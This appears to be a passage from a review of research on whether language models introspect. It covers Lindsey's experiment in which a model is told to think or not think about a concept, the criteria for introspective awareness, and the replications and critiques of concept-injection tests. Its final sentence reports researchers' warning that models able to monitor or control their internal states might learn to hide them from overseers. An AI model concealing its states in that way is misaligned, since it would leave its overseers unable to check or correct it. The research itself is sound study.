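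This result measures how many concepts moved in the expected direction, not how far they moved. The difference was still there at layer 61, almost at the end of the 62-layer network, but it could have been tiny by then, so the result doesn't conflict with the fade in Opus 4.1. The model was Gemma 3 27B, as in the earlier Gemma replication, so this tests a new setting more than a new model. Because both instructions name the object, the comparison can't show whether "do not think" suppressed anything.

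## Whether the effect shows introspection

A model can change an internal state on request without knowing anything about that state. Lindsey calls knowledge of this kind introspective awareness. A model demonstrates it by describing some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy. The description must be true. Models often fail here, for example by claiming knowledge that they lack.
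2. Grounding. The description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so in training is accurate but not grounded.
3. Internality. The state must influence the description inside the model, and not by way of text that the model has already written. A model that rereads its own strange answers and concludes that a user has tricked it fails this test.
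4. Metacognitive representation. The model must register that it is in the state before or while it reports it. Suppose that researchers push a model towards saying "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", which is a natural way to answer, and then say "love" because of the push. It would have had no recognition of the state until it finished the sentence.

The control experiment can't meet these criteria, because the model never describes its state. Lindsey concedes that the ability "may not even require introspective awareness" and expects it to rely on very different mechanisms from the abilities tested in the other three experiments. The models may still be able to introspect, since the criteria concern what a response demonstrates, and Lindsey notes that a model could introspect without saying so.

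Asking the model afterwards what it had been thinking about wouldn't tell us much about introspection, because it could get the answer "aquariums" from the instruction. A better test would keep the instruction the same and use the natural variation in how strongly the model represents aquariums. If the model's reports of how much it had thought about aquariums tracked the measured scores, and an outsider with only the text couldn't predict those scores equally well, the reports would probably depend on the internal state itself.

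### Preparing to say the word

The model may only be preparing to say "aquariums". *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, an essay on Lindsey's and related experiments, raises a similar objection to the experiments with planted concepts. Lindsey's concept vectors are taken when the model is about to discuss a word, so the essay suggests that a vector may contain an impulse to talk about the concept, or a judgment that the concept would fit what comes next. The objection applies equally to the experiment in which the model is told to strengthen or suppress a concept.

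It also applies to the earlier experiment with labelled examples. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a live readout of their brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers used several Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and sentences in which someone describes doing something moral or immoral:

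1. They chose a direction in activation space. One was the direction that best separated the moral sentences from the immoral ones. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most, and most of these had no clear meaning.
2. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to how far its activations extended along that direction.
3. They showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences, which were its only clue to the direction.
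4. They told it to imitate one of the labels, and measured its activations along the direction during the next response.

In one version of the experiment, the model wrote the response itself. In the other, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen sentence, so the wording couldn't produce the shift. The activations moved in the requested direction in both versions, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence. The models had the most control over the moral direction and the least over components that explained little of the variation. Control tended to be stronger in deeper layers and larger models.

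The version with a supplied sentence is close to Lindsey's test, and Lindsey's objection still applies. The shift may be a by-product of the model's intention to write a matching sentence, which could affect the activations even though the researchers have replaced the model's response with their own.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether these tasks require any access to activations. In a companion task, Li and colleagues had asked the model to predict the labels of new sentences. For labels based on principal components, a simple classifier given only the input, before any layer had processed it, did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction, which removed the direction's connection to morality, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label. With the original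 moral labels, it had probably learned that some sentences described bad behavior, rather than anything about its own activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the control results are equally consistent with an ordinary ability to control what the model writes.

Lindsey's prompt names the concept, so the model can follow the instruction without working out a direction from examples or inspecting its activations.

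The instruction to write nothing else should make the model less likely to plan a sentence about aquariums, but it doesn't rule this out. Gemma often added the word anyway.

The signal's return to baseline by the final layer in Opus 4 and 4.1 is better evidence, because it suggests that the model isn't about to say "aquariums" at that token, but it can't distinguish silent thought from preparation to say the word later. The final layer has to produce the next token, so a plan to say the word later might not show up there. Li and colleagues also found that the control signal fell sharply at the last layer of a small Llama model, in an experiment where preparation is a plausible explanation.

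The effect would not be trivial even if the model were only preparing to say a word. A person who silently rehearses a word is also, in a sense, preparing to say it, and "thinking about aquariums" may only involve something similar in a language model. The instruction would still have changed an internal state, but this change wouldn't give the model any knowledge of that state.

### Control and self-monitoring

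The control experiment might count as introspection under a looser definition. Even human introspection has no settled definition. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some philosophers and psychologists tie it closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

Some definitions of introspection in language models are of little help in judging this effect because they require a self-report. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Lindsey considers this too weak, because a model could meet it by reading its own transcript, and prefers a definition from Song and colleagues. Under that definition, a process is introspective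 only if it gives more reliable information about the model's states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, whom Lindsey quotes, don't require a report. They say a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its ongoing behavior. This definition seems better suited to an experiment about control, but it may be too broad. Thermostats, bodies and ordinary computer programs all regulate themselves, and few people would say that they introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat has no mental states to represent. But the control experiment provides no evidence that the model represents its own mental states either.

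The effect doesn't even show regulation of the kind a thermostat performs when it measures the temperature and responds to drift. If Lindsey's attention-tagging hypothesis is right, the instruction sets the strength of "aquariums" and nothing in the model has to check the result. Researchers could test for checking by subtracting part of the aquariums vector midway through the sentence and seeing whether later layers or tokens restore it. Restoration would suggest that something in the model tracks the signal, provided the model hadn't simply copied the word from the prompt again.

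Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. They compare this with programs that can obtain descriptions of their own values as well as use them. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector became unusually long. Its reports might be reliable, but it would not represent the activation as its own state. Using internal states is not enough for introspection either, because language models do that for every task, including judging whether a film review is positive.

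The J-lens readouts don't establish that Claude had the missing representation. When Claude concentrated on citrus fruits, words such as "imagine" and "thinking" appeared as well as "orange". Together they resemble what Lindsey's fourth criterion requires, a representation of a thought about something. But the prompt told Claude to concentrate, so "imagine" and "thinking" could come from its understanding of the instruction. Their appearance in the same readout as "orange" doesn't show that "thinking" refers to the representation of "orange", because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a state can vary together with another state without being about it.

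"Damn" and words beginning with "fail" would be stronger evidence of introspection if they reflected how well the suppression was going. Claude succeeded too rarely to settle whether they do, but researchers could simulate success by removing the forbidden concept from its activations while leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" remained, the instruction would be enough to explain it. If it disappeared, the model would probably be responding to the concept's presence, although a simple rule like the one Singh and colleagues describe could also produce that response.

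### The dispute over injected thoughts

Most of the dispute about introspection concerns Lindsey's first experiment. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added a concept vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success if the model reported detecting one before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, no released model reported one.

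This is much better evidence of introspection than the control experiment, because Lindsey changed the internal state directly and the model's report changed with it. But the report may not express awareness. The *Skepticism* essay compares the test to asking people whether they feel pain, pinching them, and taking "ouch" for a yes. A model made more likely to talk about tomatoes might say it detects a thought because that is the easiest way to bring them up. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, which counts against that explanation.

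Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Neither model reported an injection on any control trial (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The table gives the highest rates at any layer, counting only responses coherent enough to score.

| Model | Detected an injection | Also named the right concept |
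|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they answer correctly because the injected vector makes them more likely to talk about the injected concept. They also tested replacing the model's previous reply, "Ok", with the name of the concept. This improved identification more than detection, which suggests that the two use different mechanisms.

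Even detection depended partly on how the question was worded. Under injection at one layer and strength, Qwen also said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It agreed more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its answers at that layer.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell a concept injected into their activations from an unusual prompt. On some trials they left the activations alone and told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. The models may have been responding to anything unusual.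 Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test doesn't establish introspection, but not that the open models lack it. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Other results suggest that models can detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with little increase in false alarms. Later training also matters, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection is strongest when a model answers as the assistant it was trained to be.

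A 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, calls the ability to detect injections fragile. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of these experiments and repeats them on many models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. Only developers can fully examine the most plausible candidates for introspection, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

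In these injection experiments, researchers plant a state in the model and ask the model to report it. This doesn't test whether the model can strengthen or weaken a concept on instruction, which the control experiment tests by giving an instruction and measuring the state. A model could be able to report a state without being able to control it, or the reverse, and the Claude models that were best at detecting injections did not have the largest think/don't-think gaps.

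The injection results bear indirectly on control. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the detection signal carries little information about which concept is present, so it would be of little use for keeping "aquariums" in particular at the right strength. *Latent Introspection* gives a reason not to rely on denials, since a model might contain a signal that it had thought about aquariums even when it outputs a denial. Singh and colleagues address control only by criticizing the labelled-example experiment, and Shiller's conclusion is about detecting injected concepts.

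### Consciousness and concealment

Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from any of the four experiments, and their relevance depends on the theory of consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a conscious state requires a representation of that state. Lindsey's fourth criterion describes such a representation, but none of the experiments demonstrates it directly. Introspection might be irrelevant under theories that tie consciousness to biology. Under global workspace theory, which associates consciousness with information made widely available across the brain, the implications of the results might depend on the mechanisms behind them.

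Lindsey also distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience, from access consciousness, meaning the information available for reasoning, report and deliberate decisions. The experiments as a whole could arguably support a form of access consciousness, but they don't directly address subjective experience. The control experiment adds little to the case for access consciousness because it didn't test whether the model could reason with the aquariums signal or report it.

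Lindsey and Li et al. also warn that models able to monitor or control their internal states might learn to hide those states from the people who oversee them.
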